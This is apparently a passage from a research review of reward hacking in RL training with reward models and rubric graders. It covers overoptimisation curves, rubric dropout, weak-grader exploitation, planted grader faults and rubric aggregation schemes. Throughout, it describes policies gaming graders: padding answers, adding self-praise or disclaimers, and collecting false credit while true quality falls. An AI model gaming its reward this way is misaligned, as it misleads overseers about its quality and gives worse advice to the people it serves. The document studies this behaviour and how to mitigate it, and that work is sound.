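The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and on the proxy. To find where the truth score peaks, set the derivative to zero. For best-of-n, this gives $a-2bd=0$, so

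$$d^*=\frac{a}{2b},\qquad R^*=\frac{a^2}{4b}$$

For reinforcement learning, it gives $a-b\log d-b=0$, so

$$d^*=e^{a/b-1},\qquad R^*=b\,d^*$$

In an invented best-of-n case with $a=1$ and $b=0.25$, the peak is at $d=2$, which corresponds to 4 nats of KL divergence. The number of samples $n$ at the peak satisfies $\log n+1/n=5$, so $n$ is about 147.

| Samples $n$ | KL divergence (nats) | $d$ | Gain in truth score |
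|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The top of the curve is quite flat. Sixteen samples get 90 percent of the possible gain, and going past the peak to 1,000 samples loses only 5 percent of it. Losing all of it would take $d=4$, or about 24 million samples.

Reinforcement learning reaches that point much more easily. Without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. Under the formula, the truth score returns to its starting value when $d=e^{a/b}$, which is $e$ times the distance at which it peaks. If the formula holds that far out, a run about 2.7 times as long as the best one would end no better than the starting model.

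Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 samples, and it still predicted the truth score when they later ran the experiment up to 60,000. They point out that the reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start, because its slope there is infinite.

For reinforcement learning, a larger proxy helped because $b$ shrank as the proxy grew, while $a$ stayed nearly the same. With $a=1$, cutting $b$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from $d=2.7$ to $d=4.5$ and raises it from 1.36 to 1.79. More training data for the proxy also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 labelled pairs, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

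Two other results are more surprising. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak truth score at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion, with nearly the same gap between the two scores, although a larger policy might be expected to find the proxy's faults sooner. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes. They also found that a KL penalty did not improve the truth score available at any given KL divergence. The penalty made the run settle earlier, much as stopping the run early would have done. They warn that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

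They also worked out what the formula implies for developers who replace the grader during training. Suppose the run has $k$ stages of equal length, each with a new reward model trained on fresh labels, and $a$ and $b$ stay the same. Each stage covers a distance of $d/k$, so the total gain is

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(a-b\log\frac{d}{k}\right)=d\,(a-b\log d+b\log k)$$

The peak is then $k$ times as far out and $k$ times as high. This can't continue forever, because the formula fails for very short stages, and they did not test it.

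The study's main weakness is its truth score. The experiments can detect when small reward models disagree with a large one, but not when the large one is wrong about what people want.

### The same shape with rubric graders

A rubric should in principle be harder to game than a single opaque score, since each criterion specifies something definite. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this by training Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, with GRPO on medical and science rubrics averaging about 30 and 27 criteria per prompt. The training grader was gpt-4o-mini. Every 20 steps, gpt-4o-mini and a stronger grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, each marked the policy's answers to test questions, using rubrics that the policy had not trained on. The stronger grader costs about 20 times as much per token.

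In the medical run, the two scores rose together until about step 240, when the truth score peaked at 31.2 percent. It then declined, averaging 28.2 percent over steps 400 to 600, while the proxy score on the same answers climbed to 72 percent. The gap between the scores widened from 29 points to 44.

The science run went much worse. Its truth score peaked at 67.5 percent near step 200 and fell about 22 points by step 600. The late answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every one hit the length limit.

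The gap between the two scores comes from overclaims, which are criteria that the training grader credited and the stronger grader refused. At step 600, the training grader credited the medical policy with meeting 87.7 percent of the criteria, while the stronger grader credited it with only 48.7 percent. Overclaims made up 41.5 percent of all criteria, or nearly half of those the training grader credited. The opposite mistake, in which the training grader refused a criterion that the stronger grader accepted, made up 2.5 percent. In science, overclaims made up 43.4 percent and the opposite mistake 0.1 percent.

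### Could a biased grader produce the same curves?

Yang and colleagues argue that the curves would not diverge if gpt-4o-mini were merely generous and the policy had exploited nothing, because a fixed bias shifts a grader's whole curve up or down by a constant. If the training grader adds 30 points to every answer, its curve runs 30 points above the other one, and the two still rise and fall together. A fixed bias in the stronger grader can't make the curves diverge either.

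The gap between the proxy score and the true score can widen even when the policy isn't exploiting the grader. Suppose the training grader credits every criterion that an answer meets, plus a random 40 percent of those it doesn't meet. If the true share of criteria met falls from 0.50 to 0.40, the proxy score falls from 0.70 to 0.64, so the gap widens from 0.20 to 0.24. But this grader can't give a rising score to answers that are getting worse. That requires a grader that is more generous to some answers than to others, and a policy that is moving towards the answers graded more generously.

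But the argument works equally well in the other direction. Write the proxy score as $V+e_P$ and the truth score as $V+e_T$, where $V$ is the quality that the developers care about and the $e$ terms are the two graders' average errors. Then

$$\Delta(\text{proxy}-\text{truth})=\Delta e_P-\Delta e_T$$

When the curves diverge, at least one grader has become less accurate on the policy's current answers, but the curves alone don't show which. The stronger grader, for instance, might have begun to penalize long answers full of headings by marking criteria they met as unmet.

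Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't rule this out, so they also examine the answers. It is hard to argue that placeholder lists are an improvement that only gpt-4o-mini could detect, so their reading is probably right, at least for science. The evidence is weaker for medicine, where the decline is much smaller and nobody with medical training graded the answers.

### Dropping criteria at random

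Yang and colleagues suspect that the policy can exploit the rubric because it never changes. Many criteria are stock phrases, such as "well-organized", that recur across prompts. Once the policy has learned a shortcut for satisfying one of them, it is rewarded at every step and on every prompt that includes that criterion.

Their remedy is to remove a random part of each rubric, between 20 and 60 percent of the criteria in their runs, and compute the score from the rest. At least three criteria remain. The selection changes at every step, but all 16 responses to a prompt are scored on the same criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. The grader marks the whole rubric at once anyway, so the method needs no extra grading.

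On average, the removal hardly changes what the policy learns. Let $\delta_k$ be the difference between a response's verdict on criterion $k$ and the group's average verdict, so that the response leads its group by $\sum_k w_k\delta_k$ points before standardisation. If each criterion drops out independently with probability $f$, then the lead has

$$\text{mean}=(1-f)\sum_k w_k\delta_k,\qquad \text{variance}=f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2$$

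The factor $1-f$ is the same for every response, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes it. The variance, however, differs between responses. Suppose two responses both lead by 4 points, one on a single criterion and the other on four criteria worth a point each. With $f=0.5$, the first response leads by either 4 points or none, so its lead has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. The second response's lead has the same mean but a standard deviation of 1. Noisy rewards slow learning, so a trick that satisfies one criterion should spread more slowly than an improvement across many.

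Yang and colleagues offer this only as an intuition, and it doesn't account for tricks that work on many criteria at once. Vague text that touches on every topic in the rubric might earn a little false credit on each of a dozen criteria, and dropout would slow this trick no more than it slows real improvement.

The results for the 8-billion-parameter model follow. Apart from the peaks, the figures are averages over steps 400 to 600, in percent. Training reward is the training grader's score on the training prompts, with the full rubric.

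| Run | Peak truth score | Late truth score | Late overclaims | Late training reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4 | 98.0 |
| Medical, about 30% dropped | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.9 | 97.8 |
| Medical, about 50% dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2 | 97.6 |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3 | 94.8 |
| Science, about 30% dropped | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.8 | 96.3 |
| Science, about 50% dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 | 95.7 |

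A developer who saw only the training rewards in the last column would have had no reason to prefer one of these runs to another. In science, the truth scores differ by 7 points and the training rewards by 1.5. In medicine, the run with the best truth score has the lowest training reward. For the smaller models, with 4 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, the training rewards in any one comparison differ by at most 0.6 points, while the truth scores differ by 1.7 to 5.4.

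Training can still change a model after its training reward reaches 98 percent, because GRPO produces a full-sized update even when two nearly perfect scores differ only slightly. This may partly explain why the truth score kept falling when the proxy score had almost no room left to rise on the training prompts.

Dropout slows the decline without preventing it. With half the criteria dropped, the science run still lost 16.4 points from its peak. Keeping the full-rubric model from around step 200, at 67.5 percent, would have beaten the late average of every dropout run by at least 10 points. However, choosing that model requires measuring the truth score during training, and dropout doesn't. Dropout's advantage persisted when the 8-billion-parameter runs were extended to two full passes through the data. Dropping 60 percent of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none.

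There is also reason to doubt the size of the smaller gains, because nearly every setting had only one run. One setting, the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine with half the criteria dropped, had two. Their late truth scores were 26.2 and 23.1 percent, compared with 23.2 percent for the full-rubric run. The reported gain of 3 points, the largest in medicine, comes from the better run, and the other shows no gain. Identical settings can therefore produce a difference as large as any that dropout made in medicine. The science gains of 6 to 7 points for the largest model are harder to attribute to chance.

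The same caution applies to a refinement that drops similarly worded criteria together, so that a near-copy of a dropped criterion can't keep rewarding the same trick. It beat ordinary dropout in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. However, the 2.8-point gain comes from the setting with repeated runs, and in the earlier pair of runs there, ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher.

### Changing only the grader

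All of these runs used the same weak grader, so they can't show how much a better one would have helped. To test that, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open 7-billion-parameter model, separately on medical and science prompts. For each set of prompts, they did one run with GPT-4o-mini as the training grader and one with GPT-OSS-120B, a larger and considerably more expensive model. All four runs used the same training settings.

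Their name for the weighted share of new credit that the whole panel rejects is the *exploitation rate*. For criterion $k$ of prompt $i$, with weight $w_{i,k}$, let $N_{i,k}=1$ if the training grader's credit is new since the previous checkpoint, and let $J_{i,k}=1$ if all three panel members reject the criterion. Then

$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\sum_{i,k}w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}\,J_{i,k}}{\sum_{i,k}w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}}$$

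In the wool jumper example, with the stronger grader in place of the panel, suppose the policy gave the plain answer at one checkpoint and the padded answer at the next. The training grader newly credits two criteria, the safe cleaner and the hidden patch. The stronger grader rejects the hidden patch, so the exploitation rate is 1/2.

The example also shows what the exploitation rate misses. The plain answer did recommend blotting and cold water. The padded answer recommends neither but still gets credit for both. Because the plain answer already had that credit, the exploitation rate excludes both losses. The overclaim count includes them, for a total of three overclaims among the five criteria. The two measures complement each other because the exploitation rate covers only the false credit that the policy has newly gained, while the overclaim count covers all of it.

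| | GPT-4o-mini (weak) | GPT-OSS-120B (strong) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with panel before training, medical | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Wrongly credited before training, medical | 10.3% | 4.8% |
| Wrongly credited before training, science | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Exploitation rate, medical | 39% rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | 63% rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

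Under the weak grader, the proxy score rose steeply in both domains, but the panel's score soon levelled off. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250 and was 0.360 at step 450. By the end, about two thirds of the new credit the weak grader gave was credit that the whole panel refused, even though the grader had agreed with the panel on 83 percent of verdicts before training. Under the strong grader, the two scores stayed close throughout.

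The exploitation rate depends on how much real progress there is as well as how much false credit. In the science run under the weak grader, it started at 63 percent, before the policy had had much time to learn to exploit the grader. The panel's score in that run rose only from 0.302 to 0.307 in the first 50 steps, and with so little real improvement, most of the new credit was bound to be false.

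Chance errors alone don't explain the rise in the proxy score once real improvements run out. A criterion that gets credit by luck at one checkpoint tends to lose it at a later one, which leaves the proxy score flat. Under the weak grader, the proxy score was still at or near its highest value at the final checkpoint, after the panel's score had stopped rising, so the policy was gaining false credit faster than it lost it.

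As an outside check, Mahmoud and colleagues graded the medical checkpoints on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with GPT-4.1 as the grader.

| Step | Weak training grader | Strong training grader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 50 | 0.245 | 0.245 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

For the first 50 steps, training with the weak grader worked just as well as training with the strong one. The weak-grader run peaked at step 200 and later lost part of its gain. The paper reports this loss as 25 percent of the gain, but the scores it lists give 19 percent. On this evidence, a weak grader wastes much of a long run, though the model still ended clearly better than it started.

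Larger policies showed the same pattern. Models with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, trained against the weak grader on the medical prompts, also started with an exploitation rate near 39 percent and ended about 25 points higher. Their panel scores were better, but the share of false credit grew at a similar pace. This agrees with what Gao and colleagues found when they varied policy size.

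Each configuration had only one training run, and the uncertainty estimates cover the choice of test prompts but not the randomness of training. The exploitation rates under the two graders end more than 40 points apart, and the difference has the same direction in both domains, so a second run is unlikely to overturn it. The final HealthBench gap of 3.9 points is less certain because two identical dropout runs differed by 3.1 points on a harder subset of the same benchmark.

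Even when the training grader was strong, graders who saw no rubric preferred the starting model to the trained checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues also tried to detect the turning point from the policy's probabilities, without using a panel.

### Three recurring mistakes

Mahmoud and colleagues also wanted to know what kind of grader mistake was raising the policy's reward. They collected all 53,447 wrong credits from the four runs and had GPT-5.4 describe, in one sentence each, which requirement the grader had failed to enforce. The descriptions fell into three groups of similar size.

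One of the actual medical criteria illustrates all three. It requires the answer to state that "plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, leading to hemodilution" (thinner blood). The answers below are invented.

- **Partial credit for a compound criterion** (36.0 percent). The answer states that plasma increases more than red cells but never mentions that the blood gets thinner. The grader accepts one half as the whole.
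- **Treating something implied as stated** (34.6 percent). The answer mentions that mild anaemia is common in pregnancy. The grader works out the reason for itself and credits the answer with having given it.
- **Matching too loosely** (29.4 percent). The answer mentions that pregnancy changes the blood. The topic is right, and the grader doesn't check for the specific claim.

Every grader's prompt includes an instruction to consider each part of a criterion and refuse credit if any part is missing, but this is evidently not enough to prevent the mistakes in the first group.

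The weak grader wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as the strong one, but the types of mistake occurred in almost the same proportions for both graders, and those proportions barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the mistakes reflect general limits of grading against rubrics, not quirks of one model. This is plausible, but both graders came from OpenAI, as did the models that described and sorted the mistakes. Having a single model describe all the mistakes may also make different failures sound alike.

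The stable mixture also suggests that the policy learned a general habit of writing longer answers that touch on more topics, which would enlarge all three groups. If it had learned one specific trick, the corresponding group should have grown relative to the others. Consistent with a general habit, medical answers became 4.1 times as long under the weak grader, compared with 2.8 times under the strong one.

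### Adding a known fault to a grader

GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B differ in countless ways, so comparing them can't show which fault in a grader causes which habit in a policy. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, put the fault in themselves. In their test environment, called CHERRL, one grader scores the response against the rubric as usual. A second grader only checks for a particular feature, such as a blessing at the end, and the policy's reward is

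$$r=J_{\text{clean}}+0.5\,b$$

where $J_{\text{clean}}$ is the first grader's score and $b$ is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers record the two parts separately, so they can see exactly when the policy starts to collect the bonus. "Clean" only means that nobody has added a fault. The first grader, Qwen3.5-27B, has whatever faults it came with.

They tried a bonus for each of four features: particular words, a tone of blessing, praise for the response itself, and a fixed layout. For each feature, they trained Qwen3-4B on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, and on HealthBench, for eight runs in all. In six runs the policy learned to exploit the bonus, and the clean score stalled or fell while the total reward kept rising. The policy did not learn to exploit the bonus for tone on VerInstruct or for layout on HealthBench.

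Exploitation began at very different times. The researchers dated its onset to the step at which the bonus made up a noticeable part of the average reward and the feature was common among the top-scoring responses. They compared this with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any exploitation had begun. The ratio is the odds that a successful response has the feature, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does.

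| Feature | Tasks | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 |
| Layout | VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 |
| Particular words | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 |
| Tone | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 |

Features that already went along with good responses took over early, and self-praise, which at first went along with bad ones, took four to seven times as long as the early features. Six runs of one small model are few points to draw a line through, and the date for layout could be anywhere from 301 to 443 depending on the thresholds. But the order is what one would expect from the formula for a small update that Ye and Benton used. Applied to the feature instead of the truth score, it predicts that the share $p$ of responses with the feature changes in proportion to

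$$\mathrm{Cov}(J_{\text{clean}},b)+0.5\,p(1-p)$$

The first term is positive if good responses tend to have the feature and negative if bad ones do. The second is the effect of the bonus, which is tiny while the feature is rare. It is about 0.005 when one response in a hundred has the feature and 0.125, or 25 times as large, when half of them do. A slight tendency for bad responses to have the feature is therefore enough to hold it back at first. This would also explain the two runs in which nothing happened, since Wang and colleagues think the features there were too rare for the policy to discover in time.

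The absence of an onset in the first few hundred steps is therefore only weak evidence that a grader is sound. In both self-praise runs, the grader was flawed from the first step, but an evaluator who checked at step 400 would not yet have found an onset.

How fast a feature spreads after its onset seems to depend on how easily the model can produce it. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B for each feature directly, it produced the particular words every time, self-praise 95 percent of the time, and the layout only 66 percent of the time. Most features spread by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps of onset, but the layout took about 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 percent, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.

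The damage to the finished models also depended on the feature. The table shows scores on IFBench, a test of instruction following, for models trained on VerInstruct, and scores on HealthBench for models trained on HealthBench.

| Training | IFBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Clean grader | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for particular words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
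| Bonus for layout | 27.3 | not exploited |
| Bonus for tone | not exploited | 43.2 |

Every exploited bonus left the model worse than clean training did. In instruction following, all three models also ended up below the untrained one. In medicine, the bonuses for words and tone cancelled most of the gain from training, and only the bonus for self-praise left the model below the untrained one.

A general test can miss this damage. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, the model that learned self-praise on VerInstruct scored 10.5, while the one trained with the clean grader scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the judging model favors some of the same habits.

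## Incomplete criteria and criteria that offset one another

In the runs with a weak grader, the policy received credit that stronger graders did not give. But even a grader that judges every criterion correctly can give the higher score to the worse answer. The rubric may have no criterion for something that matters, or the scoring formula may let easy criteria make up for failing a critical one.

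### Answers that win only when the grader has the rubric

To look for what the rubric omits, Mahmoud and colleagues used the medical model trained with their strong grader, because false credit had affected it least. They had the three panel models compare its answers with those of the starting model. When grading with the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts. When given only the question and the two answers, the same panel preferred the starting model on 78.4 percent.

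The graders without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7.

| Dimension | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved. Some of these ratings favor short answers, however. Conciseness was one of the five dimensions, and graders were told to rank a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. The scale for factual correctness is based on the number of false claims, so a long answer scores lower than a short one with the same error rate. That seems a reasonable way to judge medical advice, but graders with other instructions might have rated the trained model higher.

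When GPT-5.4 alone compared the models without a rubric, it preferred the starting model in all four main runs. A stronger training grader reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Even so, the trained model won only 37.6 percent of comparisons in the science run with the stronger grader.

The effect was much weaker on HealthBench, where the overall rating fell by 0.24. Among prompts where both kinds of grading produced a winner, the trained model won with the rubric and the starting model won without it 33 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent on the study's own prompts.

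### Criteria for what an answer contains

HealthBench has more criteria that penalise faults, which may explain the difference. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort the 12,956 criteria in 500 of their own rubrics. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting style, carried 90.2 percent of the weight, and those that require the answer to be accurate or to leave something out carried 8.6 percent. On HealthBench the shares were 76.1 and 22.5 percent.

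Anyone who writes a rubric is likely to produce this imbalance, because it is possible to list the facts a good answer should include but not every way an answer can be false, padded or irrelevant.

During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met, by weight, rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent. On the criteria about accuracy and omission, it fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. The biggest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6 to 60.4 percent. The gain in specific factual statements, which carry about half the total weight, was only from 21.1 to 33.7 percent. A model can add the same disclaimer to almost any medical answer without knowing the specific facts that the other criteria require.

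The researchers also compared answers to the same prompt at different checkpoints. Answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (correlation of 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20), though the proportion of claims that were incorrect was not higher. Meeting the other criteria was unrelated to length.

All this evidence is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues say. Length, the number of claims and rubric scores all rise as training proceeds, so the correlations can't show that the mix of criteria caused the decline. Testing that would require changing the rubric or the formula and training again.

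### Easy criteria that pay for a missed one

Suppose someone writes that they have had crushing chest pain for an hour. A hypothetical rubric gives weight 4 to telling them to call an ambulance at once, and weight 1 to each of six easy criteria. Two of the six concern the emergency (telling them not to drive themselves and to unlock the front door), and the other four are general advice about smoking, diet, exercise and check-ups.

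One answer tells the person to call an ambulance, unlock the door and not drive. Another gives all six pieces of easy advice but never mentions an ambulance. Both score 6/10. The grader has made no mistake, but if these two answers form a GRPO group, the policy learns nothing from the difference between them.

*Additive* aggregation, the weighted sum used here, allows this because points from one criterion can replace points from any other. A *conjunctive* aggregation gives credit for a group of criteria only if all of them are met. Suppose the ambulance criterion and the two criteria that go with it form one group, with weight 6, and the general advice forms another, with weight 4.

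| Answer | Additive score | Grouped score |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance and both companions | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| All six easy criteria, no ambulance | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Everything except unlocking the door | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Grouping separates the first two answers, but as the last row shows, an answer missing one minor detail now scores no better than the one that doesn't mention an ambulance.

In general, let $q_i=1$ if the answer earns credit on criterion $i$, for a virtue or an avoided fault, and $q_i=0$ if not. With groups $I_1,\dots,I_K$, the score is

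$$R=\frac{\sum_k W_k\prod_{i\in I_k}q_i}{\sum_k W_k},\qquad W_k=\sum_{i\in I_k}|w_i|$$

This is the formula in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a paper that blames additive aggregation for much of the damage from rubric training. If the policy meets each criterion independently with probability $p_i$, the expected score changes with $p_i$ at the rate

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i}=\frac{W_k}{\sum_\ell W_\ell}\prod_{j\in I_k,\,j\ne i}p_j$$

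Meeting a criterion more often therefore raises the expected score only a little while the policy usually fails the other criteria in the same group. Suppose the policy mentions the ambulance 10 percent of the time and meets each easy criterion 90 percent of the time. The table shows how much the expected score rises if one of these probabilities goes up by ten percentage points.

| Criterion | Additive | Grouped |
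|---|---|---|
| Ambulance | 0.040 | 0.049 |
| Each companion in its group | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| Each piece of general advice | 0.010 | 0.029 |

Grouping halves the value of the other criteria in the ambulance group, as intended, but it nearly triples the value of the general advice because that group is already close to complete. Whether grouping directs the policy towards the critical advice depends on which criteria are grouped together.

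A *holistic* aggregation avoids the formula altogether and uses a single overall mark, like the best variant that Gunjal and colleagues tested.

### Higher coverage and worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests the additive score with two measures on HealthBench. *Coverage* is the score on the criteria written for each conversation, which resembles the score used in training. *Appropriateness* is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on, which check whether the answer makes the right decision for the person asking, for instance whether it states an emergency referral clearly. Neither set appeared in training.

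The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics for 300 steps of GRPO, with the weighted sum as the reward and no KL penalty. Averaged over three runs, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 and appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. With Qwen3-8B, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, graded both measures.

The 4-billion-parameter model's answers grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", one trained model replied with 10,890 characters. The grader failed that reply on both of the physicians' criteria. One of them requires that an emergency referral not be so verbose or indirect that it distracts the parent.

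In the weak-grader runs, the truth score rose for a couple of hundred steps before it started to fall. Here it fell almost immediately, from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps of a repeated set of runs. An evaluator who expects an early period of safe improvement could miss this kind of damage.

Two graders that saw no rubric agreed that the medical answers had got worse after training. Among the pairs each grader decided consistently, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answer in about 66 percent and GPT-5.6-luna in about 94 percent. The two graders disagreed about the science answers.

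### Editing answers before any training

The incentive to write such answers shows up in the reward before training starts. The researchers took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical questions, made one kind of change at a time, and recorded how much each changed the score, in points out of 100. The middle column shows the results when the grader applies the original criteria in groups. The last column shows the results with the paper's full method, *ProRubric*, which also rewrites the criteria.

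| Change to the answer | Additive | Grouped, same wording | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |
| Name a specific item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Rewording changes every score by about a point, so changes of that size mean little. Under the additive score, an answer gains far more by naming one item than it loses by deleting the key advice. If the two effects add, an answer that does both gains about 6 points overall. Grouping removes the reward for naming a stray item.

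Deleting the key advice still barely lowers the score under grouping, which is odd if grouping is meant to protect critical criteria. The untrained model's answers probably already fail most groups, and failing one more criterion in a failed group doesn't change the score. The edits are therefore better evidence that grouping stops rewarding isolated facts than that it protects the most important advice.

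### Failure clauses

Grouping can't penalise faults that no criterion mentions, such as a needless test. ProRubric therefore gives each group a *failure clause*, a condition under which the answer gets no credit for that group, whatever else it contains. Before training, a language model sorts each prompt's criteria into two to five groups and rewrites each group as a short description that ends with its failure clause. The training grader then gives one verdict per group.

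One training prompt comes from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria have a total weight of 233, which ProRubric divides among four groups.

| Group | Weight | Fails if, for example, the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the emergency | 59 | presents the situation as non-urgent |
| Possible causes | 118 | offers only harmless explanations |
| Expected tests | 36 | omits scans of both regions |
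| Clear communication | 20 | uses unexplained jargon |

An answer that presents the accident as non-urgent loses the first group but can still earn 174 of the 233 points, or 75 percent. The group scores are still added together, so one group can make up for another, only in larger units. The paper acknowledges this and gives it as the reason ProRubric's answers remain long.

### What moved appropriateness and what didn't

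ProRubric reached an appropriateness of 36.8 with Qwen3-4B, compared with 26.0 for the additive reward, and the worst of its three runs beat the best additive run. To find out why, the researchers changed other parts of the training one at a time.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Additive | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Grouped, same wording | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
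| Holistic, same criteria | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| Additive, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Additive, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Additive, KL penalty 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| ProRubric, KL penalty 0.01 | 48.0 | 30.5 | 4,900 |

Removing most of the failure clauses lowered the score by 2.3 points, no more than the variation between runs. All-or-nothing credit isn't essential either, since a version with four levels of credit per group of criteria reached 36.3. Putting all the criteria into a single group gave 36.9, but coverage was lower, and about two thirds of the GRPO groups had identical rewards and so provided no training signal.

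Cutting the answers by 42 percent hardly changed their appropriateness. The shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so this control doesn't show that length is harmless. But length can't explain everything, because ProRubric's answers were longer than the shortened ones and scored about 10 points higher. When both models were limited to 2,048 tokens, a grader without a rubric preferred ProRubric in 83 percent of the medical pairs it decided.

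**KL penalty.** A strong penalty restored most of the lost appropriateness, but coverage then rose only 1.8 points above the untrained model's. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* concludes that the penalty works by stopping learning. That is less convincing for ProRubric with a penalty of 0.01, which kept about 70 percent of additive training's coverage gain with about a fifth of its loss in appropriateness. This looks like the best compromise in the table. The researchers had predicted that ProRubric would lead by at least 5 points under the strongest penalty, but it led by 4.3.

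The researchers tripled the weight of the criteria marked critical, gave no weight to duplicates and formatting, and penalized needless tests, but appropriateness stayed at about 25. Raising the weight of critical criteria should have improved it if the policy were mainly exploiting the small penalty for missing them. The result fits better with the other half of the paper's explanation, that summing the criteria rewards every extra piece of material.

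Scores from a model in the training grader's family also showed coverage rising and appropriateness falling, but the fall was 8.2 points instead of 28.1. GPT-5.6-luna gave much lower scores overall but ranked the models in nearly the same order as DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

The researchers also trained the model to imitate responses released with the rubrics, each chosen as the best of six by rubric score. The imitation-trained model scored 66.3 on appropriateness, well above the untrained model, so answers that score high on these rubrics need not be bad. It matched ProRubric on medical coverage, which makes plain imitation the better method on the two measures taken together. It did worse elsewhere, losing 5.7 points on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

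### Is the rubric or the sum to blame?

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the decline to what the rubrics omit, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it largely to summing the criteria's scores. The best evidence for the second view is the run that grouped the criteria without changing their wording, which raised appropriateness by 8.9 points. Since the rubric omits the same things in both runs, omission alone can't account for that part of the loss.

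But 8.9 points is only about a third of the 28.1 that additive training lost, and even the model trained with the full method scores 17 points below the untrained model. The success of the holistic mark is weak evidence that summing the criteria caused the loss, because a grader giving an overall mark can also take off points for padding that no criterion mentions. ProRubric's failure clauses also add requirements, so the full method changes both the criteria and how their scores are combined.

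An experiment in the paper's appendix supports Mahmoud and colleagues more than the main text suggests. The researchers added one criterion to every rubric, requiring the response to answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. They still scored responses with the ordinary sum.

| | Without the extra criterion | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |
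| Holistic | 36.7 | 44.1 |

Adding one missing criterion helped the additive reward almost as much as regrouping all the existing ones. The researchers don't count this criterion as part of their method because it asks for nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria. Excluding it is fair when comparing methods, but the overlap makes the result more relevant to this dispute because it shows the effect of supplying what the rubric left out. The new criterion also had a large weight, between a sixth and a third of the total.

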